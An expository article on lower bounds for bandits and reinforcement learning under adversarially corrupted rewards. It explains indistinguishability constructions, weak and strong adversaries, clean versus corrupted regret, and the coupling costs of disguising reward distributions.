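# Indistinguishability Constructions in Corruption Lower Bounds for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning

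## Bandits, decision processes and corruption budgets

A multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice in which a learner sees the outcome only of the option it picks. For example, a platform that shows one advert per page view learns whether the user clicked on that advert but nothing about the others. Standard algorithms assume that each option's outcomes are drawn from a fixed distribution. Click fraud and fake reviews break that assumption, and researchers have studied how much a learner must lose when an adversary can alter a limited amount of its feedback. A corruption lower bound is a loss that no algorithm can avoid under such an adversary. Most proofs of these bounds use the same argument, in which the adversary makes different problems look alike to the learner.

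### Arms, gaps and regret

In the K-armed bandit, each arm a has a reward distribution on [0, 1] with a mean μ(a) unknown to the learner. The learner pulls one arm in each of T rounds. The gap Δ(a) of an arm is the best arm's mean minus μ(a).

In a bandit with two Bernoulli arms, each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. If arm 1 gives 1 with probability 0.6 and arm 2 with probability 0.5, then arm 1 is best and arm 2 has a gap of 0.1, the difference between their means. A learner that pulls arm 2 in 300 of 1,000 rounds loses 300 × 0.1 = 30 in expected reward. This loss is its pseudo-regret, the sum over rounds of the gap of the arm it pulled. The gaps are computed from the true means, not the observed rewards. Here, "regret" without qualification means pseudo-regret.

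Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, measure regret on the true means, even though the learner sees corrupted rewards. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), who introduced the model in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, measure it on the corrupted rewards. Switching from corrupted to clean rewards changes the learner's total and the benchmark arm's total by at most C each, where C is the adversary's budget, so the two regrets differ by at most 2C. This hardly affects an upper bound that already contains a multiple of C, but it determines whether a lower bound proportional to C can hold. Exp3, an algorithm built for fully adversarial rewards, keeps regret on corrupted rewards to order √T at any level of corruption, whereas on true means an adversary can make every learner lose an amount proportional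 to C. Gupta and colleagues explain that both results hold because, on their hard instance, Exp3 loses on the clean rounds and gains about as much on the corrupted ones.

An episodic Markov decision process (MDP) adds states to the bandit. The learner plays episodes of H steps. At each step it observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The mean reward and the distribution of the next state both depend on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state at every step, and its value is the expected total reward over an episode. The regret of one episode is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the learner used. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) computes both values on the uncorrupted process. With a single state and H = 1, the process is a bandit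 whose arms are the actions. An instance is one fully specified bandit or MDP, with its true reward and transition distributions.

### The corruption protocol

Each round in the model of Lykouris and colleagues runs as follows.

1. The learner fixes a probability for each arm.
2. Nature draws a clean reward for every arm.
3. The adversary looks at these clean rewards, at the learner's probabilities and at the history of earlier rounds, and replaces each reward with any value between 0 and 1.
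4. The learner draws one arm according to its probabilities.
5. The learner sees the altered reward of that arm and nothing else.

The distribution of feedback before step 3 is the clean law. The distribution the learner actually faces is the observed law.

Write r(t, a) for the clean reward of arm a in round t and r̃(t, a) for the altered one. The adversary must satisfy

Σₜ maxₐ |r̃(t, a) − r(t, a)| ≤ C

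on every possible run. Because of the maximum, an adversary that has paid to change one arm's reward can change the others by the same amount for free. Turning arm 1's reward from 1 to 0 costs one unit, and turning arm 2's from 0 to 1 in the same round adds nothing to the bill.

The sum measures the total size of the changes, while some papers count the rounds that the adversary changes. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an adversary that changes at most C rounds makes changes that total at most C, so a lower bound proved with such an adversary holds under either convention. However, an adversary whose changes total at most C may change more than C rounds. For example, lowering the reward by 0.02 in each of 1,000 rounds changes all 1,000 rounds, but the total is only 20.

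In ε-contamination, a model from robust statistics, each observation is corrupt with a fixed probability ε. A corruption budget instead lets the adversary choose when to corrupt, so it can use the whole budget at the start. Active arm elimination permanently discards an arm once its average falls clearly below another's, so corrupting the first O(log T) rounds can make it discard the best arm. Because the budget must hold on every possible run, a randomized adversary must stay within C even on the runs where it corrupts the most. Gupta and colleagues instead let C be random and state their guarantees in terms of the amount of corruption the adversary actually used.

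In an MDP the adversary can alter transitions as well as rewards, and papers again define the corruption budget C differently. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, count corrupted episodes, in each of which the adversary may substitute an arbitrary MDP. Their regret compares policies on the MDP in force in each episode, including corrupted ones, and they bound it by the regret on the true MDP plus CH. Wei and colleagues instead measure the size of the corruption. For each episode, they take the largest change in the sum of expected reward and expected next-state value, over all states, actions and value functions bounded between 0 and 1, and multiply it by H. C is the total over episodes. A budget of 10 can therefore mean ten arbitrarily corrupted episodes under the first definition, or small changes spread over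 thousands of episodes under the second.

### Weak and strong adversaries

A weak adversary, like the one in the protocol above, commits to its changes before the learner draws an arm, and the largest change to any arm's reward counts against its corruption budget. A strong adversary sees the drawn arm before making changes, and only the change to that arm's reward counts.

Suppose the learner pulls arm 1 with probability 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds, and the adversary wants arm 1 to look as if its reward is always 0. Arm 1's clean reward is 1 in about 600 of the rounds. A weak adversary can't tell which of these rewards the learner will see, so it has to erase all of them, using about 600 units of corruption. A strong adversary erases only the ones the learner is about to see, using about 60. The ratio is one over the probability of the pull, so a strong adversary needs the least corruption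 to disguise rarely sampled actions. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, identify this as the difficulty of their problem. Many algorithms divide an observed reward by the probability of having pulled the arm, which keeps the estimate unbiased when feedback is clean. If a strong adversary waits to corrupt rewards until the learner pulls a rare arm, this division multiplies each unit of corruption by the same factor.

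Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that strong and weak adversaries can be distinguished either by when they act or by how the budget counts their corruption. A strong adversary can plan a change to each arm before the learner draws one, then apply only the change planned for the drawn arm. Every adversary can therefore be modeled as moving before the draw, with the budget counting the planned change to the drawn arm for a strong adversary and the largest planned change to any arm for a weak one. For a given plan, the strong count is never larger than the weak count.

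The separation depends on the learner's randomisation. If the learner is deterministic, a weak adversary can also predict the next arm and corrupt only that one, so the two counts of corruption are equal. In linear bandits, an action is a vector in d dimensions and its mean reward is a linear function of that vector. Liu and colleagues prove that, consequently, a randomised algorithm for this problem can limit the loss from weak corruption to about √d times the budget, while every deterministic algorithm must lose about d times the budget in the worst case.

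Names vary enough to cause misreadings, and so does the letter C.

| Paper | Moves before the draw | Moves after the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | "adaptive" adversary, budget C | not studied |
| Wang and colleagues | "medium" adversary or "corruption", budget C′ | "strong" adversary or "attack", budget C |
| Liu and colleagues | "weak", budget C∞ | "strong", budget C |

The second row comes from *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* by Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), who use "weak" only for an oblivious adversary, one that does not react to the learner. They also find that in the K-armed bandit with a known budget, the unavoidable loss due to corruption is proportional to C′ under the weak adversary and to KC under the strong one.

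### What a lower bound asserts

In a typical corruption lower bound, for every learner there are an instance and an adversary with budget C that make the learner's expected regret at least cC, where the constant c does not depend on the learner. The usual shorthand is regret Ω(C). The course notes *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* use the same form for hypothesis tests, where every test errs at least some stated fraction of the time.

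In a corruption lower bound, the learner is fixed first, and whoever proves the theorem may then tailor the instance and the adversary to that algorithm, though not to its future coin tosses. If the instance is fixed first, the claim is false. For example, if arm 1 is best, a learner that always pulls arm 1 has zero regret whatever the adversary does, because it ignores its feedback. A lower bound therefore needs at least two instances with different best arms, so that such a learner does badly on one of them. Wang and colleagues state their KC bound for a "given" bandit game and claim that every algorithm has an attack that ruins it. Read literally, with the game fixed first, this fails for a learner that always pulls that game's best arm, so the instance must also be chosen after the algorithm.

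A lower bound for a known budget holds even if the learner takes C as an input and uses a different algorithm for each C. It therefore also applies to learners that do not know C. The Ω(C) bound of Gupta and colleagues is an example.

Lower bounds for an unknown budget also use the fact that one algorithm must handle every level of corruption, including none. They are usually conditional on the learner's performance on clean data, as in the lower-bound theorem of Lykouris and co-authors. For the K-armed bandit, Wang and colleagues show that if a learner has regret R without corruption, a strong adversary with a budget of order R can make its regret linear in T. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) gives a counterpart for bandits with a continuum of arms, in which the linear regret occurs with probability at least one half.

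Over a million rounds, a learner with clean regret of order √T is vulnerable to a strong adversary with a budget of order 1,000, about 0.1% of the rounds. Yet a two-armed learner that knows C = 1,000 in advance can keep its regret to a few thousand (both figures omit constants and logarithms). These results are compatible because the informed learner widens its margins of error to allow for 1,000 units of corruption, and may therefore incur regret of order C even without corruption.

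### Two measures of how alike two distributions are

The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A. For the two Bernoulli arms with means 0.6 and 0.5, the distance is |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.1, attained by the event "the reward is 1" and equally by "the reward is 0". If someone sees a single reward and must say which arm produced it, the probability of error under arm 1 plus the probability of error under arm 2 is at least 1 minus this distance, or 0.9, compared with 1 for blind guessing.

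The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio P/Q when the data come from P. For the same pair, with natural logarithms, it is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.1094 − 0.0893 = 0.0201.

Swapping the two arms gives 0.0204, so the order of the arguments matters slightly here, and it can matter much more in other cases. Proofs use KL divergence because it adds across independent samples. A hundred independent rewards have a divergence of about 2.01, whereas total variation can never exceed 1 and has no such simple rule for combining samples. A bandit learner accumulates divergence only from the arms it pulls, so an arm it avoids adds none. If the adversary makes the observed laws of two instances identical, both measures are zero and stay zero however long the learner plays.

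Even without corruption, bandit lower bounds need two instances that meet conflicting requirements. *Lecture 8*, a set of course notes, calls these "competition", meaning that actions good on one instance are bad on the other, and "similarity", meaning that the learner cannot reliably tell the instances apart. A large gap creates competition but makes the instances easy to distinguish, so without corruption the gap must shrink as T grows. An adversary with a corruption budget can make the instances look similar while the gap stays large.

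An indistinguishability construction uses two or more instances with different best actions, so that no single way of playing does well on all of them. The adversary spends its budget to make the learner's feedback the same, or nearly the same, on each instance. The learner then plays nearly the same way on all of them, and its regret is large on at least one.

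## Two instances that show the learner the same data

The simplest indistinguishability constructions use only two instances, A and B. They all rest on one short lemma, which has four premises.

1. For the first n rounds, A and B have the same observed law. After any history, and for any action, the learner's feedback has the same distribution on both.
2. No action is good on both instances. Every action has a gap of at least Δ on A or on B.
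3. On each instance, the adversary that produces this observed law stays within the budget C.
4. Regret is the sum of gaps computed from the clean rewards.

Under these premises, any learner's expected regrets on A and B sum to at least nΔ, so at least one of them is at least nΔ/2.

To prove this, think of the learner as a rule that turns the history so far, plus some coin tosses of its own, into the next action. In round 1 the history is empty, so the action has the same distribution on A and B. By the first premise the feedback then has the same distribution too, and so does the history that the learner carries into round 2. Repeating the step shows that, for every t up to n, the learner takes action a in round t with the same probability on both instances. Call this probability p(t, a), and write Δᴬ(a) and Δᴮ(a) for the gaps of action a on the two instances. The expected regrets of round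 t sum to

Σₐ p(t, a) × [Δᴬ(a) + Δᴮ(a)] ≥ Δ,

because the bracket is at least Δ for every action and the probabilities sum to 1. Over n rounds this gives nΔ. Later rounds cannot reduce the total, since gaps are never negative.

This calculation does not use the budget. The third premise limits n, the number of rounds for which the adversary has enough budget to make the two instances look the same, and so turns nΔ/2 into a multiple of C.

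The lemma also holds when a fair coin picks the instance. Even if the learner knows A, B and the adversary's method, its average regret is at least nΔ/2 as long as it doesn't know the result of the flip. This average can't come only from rare runs with very high regret. If Δ = 1, the regret over n rounds is at most n, so on one of the instances it must reach n/4 with probability at least one third. Otherwise the average would be below n/3 + (2/3)(n/4) = n/2.

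### When the first two premises fail

The first premise fails when the learner can get clean data. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) studies N agents that pull arms in parallel and can verify a limited number of pulls, whose rewards the adversary cannot corrupt. If the adversary's budget is a constant fraction of all NT pulls, no team can keep its regret sublinear without verification. On the order of K/Δ² verified pulls, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to make the team's regret independent of the budget, where Δ is the smallest gap. For example, if one arm always gives reward 0 and the other always gives 1, a single verified pull shows which is better. The learner can also slowly gather evidence when the observed distributions are close but unequal, and a proof then has to bound how much evidence it can gather.

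The second premise fails if some action is close to optimal on both instances. Suppose A gives reward 1 on arm 1 and 0 on arm 2, B gives the reverse, and a third arm gives 0.9 on both. A learner that always pulls arm 3 loses only 0.1 per round on either instance, even if it can't tell them apart. The proof uses only the sum of an action's gaps on the two instances, which is 0.2 for arm 3 and 1 for the others, so adding arm 3 lowers the guaranteed regret from n/2 to n/10.

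The premise can also hold with infinitely many arms. In *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020) let the learner choose any point between 0 and 1 and observe the value of an unknown smooth function there. They take two functions with values between −1 and 1 such that wherever one is within 1/2 of its maximum, the other is at least 1/2 below its own. For the first C rounds, the adversary shifts every value to 0, which requires corruption of at most 1 per round. With n = C and Δ = 1/2, the lemma gives a regret of at least C/4 on one of the functions.

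### Swapping the rewards of two arms

Gupta and colleagues apply this reasoning to two arms with noiseless rewards. In instance A, arm 1 always has reward 1 and arm 2 always has reward 0. In instance B, the rewards are reversed. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads. It leaves the rewards in later rounds unchanged.

If C = 100, the swapping lasts 200 rounds. On A, arm 1 shows 1 after tails and 0 after heads, and on B it shows the reverse. Arm 2 always shows the opposite of arm 1. On either instance, whichever arm the learner pulls, it sees a fair coin toss that is independent of everything before.

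The first premise therefore holds with n = 200, and the second with Δ = 1. A swap changes both rewards by 1 but counts as one unit of corruption for a weak adversary. The expected corruption is 200 × 1/2 = 100. The two regrets sum to 200, so the learner's regret is at least 100 on one of the instances.

For this pair, the figure is almost exact. A learner that alternates between the arms for 200 rounds has regret of exactly 100 on both instances. In round 201 it pulls arm 1, sees a clean reward, and knows from then on which arm to pull, so its total regret is at most 101.

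The argument holds even if the learner knows C. Suppose the learner knows that C = 100 and that the adversary swaps only in rounds 1 to 200, and does so with probability 1/2. The learner should then ignore what it sees in those rounds, but it still has to pull an arm in each of them. Because the construction needs 2C rounds, the bound holds for every C up to T/2.

Gupta and colleagues also show that a learner can recover from an attack of this kind with little further regret. If all the corruption falls in the first C rounds and the learner does not know C, it can run active arm elimination and restart it at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each restart discards the earlier data, and the regret is of order C plus the usual sum of 1/Δ(a) over the worse arms, up to logarithmic factors.

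The instances do not need noisy rewards because the adversary's coin flips supply the randomness. In an uncorrupted bandit with deterministic rewards of 0 and 1, one pull identifies the instance, so a lower bound based on noise would be close to zero. The loss from corruption is therefore separate from the loss from noise, and a proof can derive each on its own instances. Wang and colleagues combine the classical √(KT) bound with their KC bound into a single bound of order √(KT) + KC, using the fact that the larger of two lower bounds is at least half their sum.

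The result also holds in prediction with expert advice, where the learner sees the loss of every option after each round rather than only that of the arm it pulls. In *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020) give mean losses of 0 and 1 to two experts at random and let the adversary show a loss of 0 for both during the first C rounds. The learner can't tell which expert is better during those rounds, so its expected regret is at least C/2. Gupta and colleagues' swap also works in this setting, since the pair of rewards is equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1) on both instances.

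Full information does help with the part of the regret that does not depend on C. Amir and colleagues prove that the best possible regret with N experts is of order log(N)/Δ + C, whereas in bandits the first term grows in proportion to the number of arms. They achieve this bound with a version of the multiplicative weights algorithm that does not need C as an input.

The swap stays within its budget of 100 only on average. The number of swaps in 200 rounds has a standard deviation of about 7, and nearly half of all runs exceed 100. If the budget must hold on every run, the adversary has to stop once its total corruption reaches C, as in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026).

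### Altering both instances or only one

The swap is a symmetric design, in which the adversary alters both instances so that the learner observes the same distribution in each. In a one-sided design, the adversary leaves A unchanged and alters B to look like A. For the two instances with rewards 1 and 0, and a budget of 100, four disguises compare as follows.

| Rewards shown for arms 1 and 2 | Cost per round on A | Cost per round on B | Rounds covered | Regret on the worse instance, at least |
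|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 in random order | 1/2 on average | 1/2 on average | 200 | 100 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 200 | 100 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 and 0, as on A | 0 | 1 | 100 | 50 |

The first three rows are symmetric and the last is one-sided. Showing 1/2 on both arms uses as much corruption as swapping does on average, and it stays within the budget on every run. However, it changes all 200 rounds, while swapping changes 100 on average. Swapping is therefore better for an adversary whose budget counts changed rounds, or one that can only show rewards of 0 or 1. Amir and colleagues show 0 on both arms, which guarantees half as much regret. Lykouris and colleagues get the same C/2 from two arms with a gap of 1 that the adversary makes identical for C rounds.

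The lemma alone cannot give a lower bound above 100 for any construction that disguises both arms in every round. Arm 1's mean is 1 above arm 2's on A and 1 below it on B, so the two adversaries together must shift the difference by 2 in every round to make the instances look the same. One unit of corruption shifts the difference by at most 2, by lowering one arm by 1 and raising the other by 1. The adversaries therefore use at least 1 unit per round between them, and two budgets of 100 last at most 200 rounds. Showing zeros uses more corruption than necessary because it lowers one arm without raising the other. The one-sided design uses the minimum in each round but leaves the budget on A unused.

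If the horizon T is long enough, the bound does not depend on the gap Δ. Suppose the arms give rewards of 0.55 and 0.45 on A and the reverse on B, and the adversary shows 0.5 for both. This uses 0.05 of the corruption budget per round, so a budget of 100 lasts 2,000 rounds. Each wrong pull adds 0.1 to the learner's regret, so the regrets on A and B over those rounds again sum to 2,000 × 0.1 = 200. In general, the adversary uses Δ/2 of its budget C per round and can continue for 2C/Δ rounds. Each wrong pull adds Δ to the regret, so Δ cancels from the bound. If T is smaller than 2C/Δ, the game ends before the budget is used up, and the bound is TΔ/2.

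A one-sided design gives a smaller lower bound on regret on the worse instance than a symmetric design does, but A is free of corruption, so anything known about the learner's performance on clean data applies to A. In the last row of the table, the two regrets sum to at least 100. If the learner's regret on clean data is at most 10, its regret on B must be at least 90. A symmetric design doesn't allow this inference because neither of its instances is clean, and it doesn't show which of the two the learner does badly on.

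Lykouris and colleagues use a one-sided design in their lower bound for learners whose regret is logarithmic on clean data. The corruption is either 0 or C, and the adversary alters only the best arm. A strong adversary can carry out such designs with very little corruption if the learner rarely pulls the altered arm.

Pairing a clean instance with a corrupted one can also make a proof harder. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) considers such a pair for bandits whose actions must satisfy constraints. One instance is purely random, and the other has corrupted losses and constraints for a single action. The lower bound for bandit feedback is still a conjecture. The corruption budget is too small to hide the difference between the instances by itself, so noise and corruption have to hide it together, and the standard techniques handle only one or the other.

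### Clean and corrupted regret

Exp3's √T regret guarantee holds at any level of corruption, which seems to contradict the fourth premise. With T = 10,000 and C = 2,500, √T is 100, but under the swap construction every learner has regret of at least 2,500 on one of the two instances.

The example with C = 100 illustrates numerically Gupta and colleagues' reply that Exp3's guarantee bounds regret measured with corrupted rewards. Suppose the instance is A and the learner pulls each arm half the time during the 200 rounds. The table shows the learner's average regret relative to arm 1.

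| Rounds | Number | Regret on clean rewards | Regret on corrupted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not swapped | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Swapped | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 0 |

In the rounds without a swap, the learner pulls arm 2 about 50 times and loses 1 each time, on both clean and corrupted rewards. It also pulls arm 2 about 50 times in the swapped rounds. These pulls lose another 50 on clean rewards, but on corrupted rewards they gain 50, which cancels the earlier loss, because arm 2 now gives a reward of 1 and arm 1 gives 0. Each arm's corrupted reward is therefore 1 half the time, so every gap is zero during the disguise, and the lemma, which multiplies n by the gap, gives a lower bound of zero.

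A learner that always pulls arm 2 has a clean regret of 200 over the 200 rounds and an average corrupted regret of 0. The difference is 2C, the most that a budget of C allows. The guarantee for Exp3 therefore implies a clean regret of order √T plus at most 2C, which is consistent with the lower bound of C.

Gupta and colleagues consider corrupted regret arguably the wrong measure for click fraud and fake reviews, because the platform has no interest in pleasing the fraudsters. They also define a regret that counts only the rounds the adversary did not corrupt. This regret is 50 in the example, so a lower bound proportional to C also holds under this measure.

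Other applications call for corrupted regret. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, bases the choice on what the adversary corrupts. Corrupted losses should count if an expert's forecasts themselves become worse, since anyone who follows them bears the loss, but clean losses should count if the adversary only distorts the learner's view of the losses. Di and Gu use clean rewards even in a problem where an adversary also chooses the clean rewards. They give this as one of two reasons why strong corruption differs from the adversary's choice of clean rewards; the other is that strong corruption depends on the action the learner has just taken.

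A lower bound on corrupted regret requires a different strategy from the adversary. If the adversary makes the arms identical, the learner has no corrupted regret, so the adversary must shrink the gap without closing it. Suppose it reduces the gap from Δ to about 1/√n for n rounds. The learner cannot reliably detect a gap this small in n rounds, so its regret is about n × 1/√n = √n. The adversary uses about Δ/2 of its budget C in each round, so n is about 2C/Δ and the regret is of order √(C/Δ). With C = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, the adversary can continue for 20,000 rounds, and √n is about 141. When regret is measured on clean rewards, the same budget and gap give a lower bound of 1,000.

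Ito proves a lower bound of order √(CN/Δ) + N/Δ for bandits with N arms by shrinking gaps in this way. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the same idea to two mirror-image instances with gap Δ. The adversary shrinks the gap to 1/(4√T) on both without changing which action is best. This takes slightly less than Δ/2 of corruption per round, for a total between 3ΔT/8 and ΔT/2.

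Upper bounds on corrupted regret come close to this lower bound. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, use the fact that corrupted regret is at least the clean regret minus 2C. A learner that often pulls bad arms therefore has large corrupted regret unless C is large, and their algorithm's guarantee limits that regret. Their bound matches Ito's up to a logarithm of T. Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, replace log T in the corruption term with a logarithm that shrinks as C grows.

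Ito notes that a square-root bound on corrupted regret implies a bound linear in C on clean regret, because the two measures differ by at most 2C and √(C/Δ) is at most (C + 1/Δ)/2. The converse fails. The swap and the zeroed losses of Amir and colleagues both show that linear dependence on C is the best possible for clean regret.

The choice of measure also determines whether a lower bound needs a condition on the learner. Lykouris and colleagues observe that when loss is measured on clean rewards, a loss proportional to C is unavoidable, however the learner behaves without corruption. When loss is measured on corrupted rewards, Exp3 is a counterexample to any such claim once C is well above √T, and their lower bound covers only learners that do very well on clean data. Against these learners, the adversary uses its corruption budget early to make the best arm look worse than the other. The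 learner then avoids the best arm for many uncorrupted rounds. Clean and corrupted rewards are the same in those rounds, and no gains offset the losses.

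## What it costs to disguise a reward distribution

The two-instance lemma turns rounds in which two instances look the same into a lower bound on regret, and the corruption budget limits the number of such rounds. When rewards are noiseless, the budget used in a round is easy to calculate, because showing 0 in place of 1 uses one unit. But most bandits have noisy rewards, so the adversary has to make draws from one distribution look like draws from another, and some ways of doing this use far more of the budget than others.

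In one example, instances A and B each have two Bernoulli arms. Arm 2 has mean 0.5 on both, while arm 1 has mean 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, so arm 1 is best on A and arm 2 is best on B, each by a gap of 0.1. In this one-sided design, the adversary corrupts only A, where it makes arm 1 look as if its mean were 0.4. The adversary has a corruption budget of C = 100 and is weak, so changes to arm 1's reward count against the budget whether or not the learner pulls arm 1.

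### Every disguise is a coupling

In each round on A, the adversary sees arm 1's clean reward X, which is 1 with probability 0.6, and reports a reward Y, which must be 1 with probability 0.4. A coupling is a joint distribution of X and Y in which each has its prescribed distribution. Any rule for choosing Y after seeing X that gives Y the right distribution produces a coupling. Conversely, the adversary can implement any coupling by drawing Y from its conditional distribution given X. Minimizing the expected cost of the disguise therefore means minimizing it over all couplings.

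If the adversary ignores X and draws a fresh Y with mean 0.4, the two differ with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and 100 units last about 192 rounds on average. If it instead leaves every 0 alone and turns each 1 into 0 with probability 1/3, Y still has mean 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, but X and Y differ with probability only 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, so 100 units last 500 rounds on average. No rule can change rewards less often, because the mean has to fall by 0.2 and each change lowers a reward by at most 1.

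The adversary needs a fresh coin toss for each 1 to decide whether to erase it. If it erased exactly every third 1 instead, the reported rewards would have the right long-run frequency, but they would not be independent, whereas the rewards on B are. A learner could look for the pattern, but the lemma requires the two instances to have the same feedback distribution after any history.

### Budgets that count altered rounds

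If the budget counts altered rounds, however large the change, the expected budget used per round is the probability that X and Y differ. The minimum of this probability over all couplings of X and Y is the total variation distance between their distributions.

No coupling can make the probability that X ≠ Y smaller than the total variation distance. Take any set S of reward values and compare the probability that X lies in S with the probability that Y does. Outcomes with X = Y contribute equally to both and cancel, so the difference is at most the probability that X ≠ Y. *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024) gives this argument and constructs a maximal coupling, which attains the bound. Total variation is therefore the smallest fraction of rounds that an adversary must alter to make one distribution look like the other.

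A maximal coupling gives the adversary the following recipe, where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities, or densities, of the value x under the clean and target distributions.

1. On seeing the clean reward x, keep it with probability q(x)/p(x), or always if this ratio is above 1.
2. Otherwise, replace it with a value drawn from those where q exceeds p, in proportion to the excess q − p.

At each value, the kept rewards contribute the smaller of p and q, and the replacements supply the rest of q. In the example, the ratio q/p is 0.6/0.4 for a reward of 0, so the adversary keeps every 0. For a reward of 1 the ratio is 0.4/0.6, so the adversary keeps two thirds of the 1s and replaces the rest with 0, the only value where q exceeds p. This is the same rule as before, and it changes a reward with probability 0.2, which equals the total variation distance between p and q.

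*The random geometry of equilibrium phases* notes that a coupling that attains the minimum always exists but is generally not unique. When rewards take many values, the adversary can pair the values it removes with the values it inserts in different ways. The pairing doesn't affect the number of altered rounds, but it can affect how much the rewards change.

### Budgets that measure the size of the changes

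If the budget adds up the sizes of the changes, the expected cost of a round is the average of |X − Y|. Its smallest value over all couplings is the Wasserstein-1 distance. For rewards on a line there is an explicit formula for it. Write F(t) and G(t) for the probabilities that X and Y, respectively, are at most t. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between these two curves,

∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt.

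The proof in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) writes |X − Y| as the length of the interval of thresholds t between X and Y. Under any coupling, a given t separates X from Y with probability at least |F(t) − G(t)|, because X and Y fall below t with probabilities F(t) and G(t). Integrating over t shows that the average change, E|X − Y|, is at least the area between F and G.

Matching the two distributions percentile by percentile attains this area. If U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and X and Y are the values at that percentile of their own distributions, then X is at most t when U ≤ F(t), and Y is at most t when U ≤ G(t). Exactly one of these holds when U falls between F(t) and G(t), which has probability |F(t) − G(t)|. In the example, F is 0.4 and G is 0.6 everywhere between 0 and 1, so the area is 0.2.

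*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the cost of a disguise is at least the difference in means. The cost equals that difference when X stochastically dominates Y, meaning that X's value is at least as high as Y's at every percentile. The percentile coupling then only lowers rewards, so the average size of the change is the mean of X minus the mean of Y. *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (2021) proves the equality for values that are strictly higher at every percentile. Bernoulli distributions don't meet this condition, since both have the value 1 at the top percentiles, but the proof also holds when the values are equal at some percentiles.

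When neither distribution dominates the other, the difference in means understates the corruption required. Suppose an arm always gives 0.5, and the adversary wants it to look like a fair coin with rewards 0 and 1. The means are equal, yet the adversary has to move every reward by 0.5. Matching only the means would not satisfy the lemma, because a single reward of 0.5 would let the learner rule out the coin.

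### Percentiles of general reward laws

*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* uses percentile matching to prove a lower bound for generalized linear bandits. In this setting, each action has a score that is linear in unknown parameters, the mean reward increases with the score, and rewards come from an exponential family such as the Gaussian, Bernoulli or Poisson. When two actions have different scores, the likelihood ratio of the better action's rewards to the worse action's increases with the reward, so the better action's distribution stochastically dominates the other. The adversary can therefore make the better action look like the worse one by changing its reward by an expected amount equal to the gap between the two mean rewards.

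To match percentiles, the adversary has to know which percentile a reward represents. For a continuous distribution, a reward R is at percentile F(R). With discrete rewards the answer is ambiguous, since a reward of 1 from a Bernoulli arm with mean 0.6 could stand for any percentile from the 40th to the 100th. The adversary resolves this by drawing V uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting

U = F(R⁻) + V × [F(R) − F(R⁻)],

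where F(R⁻) is the probability of a reward strictly below R. It then reports the target distribution's value at percentile U. In the example, a reward of 1 gives U = 0.4 + 0.6V. Since the target distribution has value 1 only above the 60th percentile, the adversary reports 0 whenever V is at most 1/3, which again erases one third of the 1s.

For some feedback, the adversary can use a simpler method with the same expected corruption. Suppose a platform reports the share of clicks among ten page views, and the adversary wants an advert with click rate 0.6 to look like one with click rate 0.4. It can delete each click independently with probability 1/3. The number of remaining clicks then has exactly the binomial distribution of an advert with click rate 0.4, and the reported share falls by 0.2 on average. The same method works for Poisson event counts. Deleting each event independently with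 probability 1/3 turns a rate of 6 per hour into a rate of 4, which lowers the hourly count by 2 on average.

### When the two costs differ

With rewards of 0 and 1, every change has size 1, so the number of changes equals their total size. For other rewards between 0 and 1, the smallest total size needed for a disguise is never more than the smallest number of changes needed, because no change exceeds 1. The click shares illustrate how large the gap can be. Thinning alters the reported share whenever it deletes at least one click, which happens in 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of rounds, while a maximal coupling alters it in only about 47%. Both methods only lower the share, so the average size of the change under each is the difference in means, 0.2.

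The costs differ more clearly for Gaussian rewards. If two arms have the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, the percentile coupling lowers every reward by Δ, so the cost by size is Δ for any σ. The cost by count is the total variation distance, 2Φ(Δ/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When Δ is small compared with σ, this is about 0.4 × Δ/σ. The table uses Δ = 0.1.

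| Standard deviation σ | Share of rounds altered, at least | Average size per round, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.383 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | almost 1 | 0.1 |

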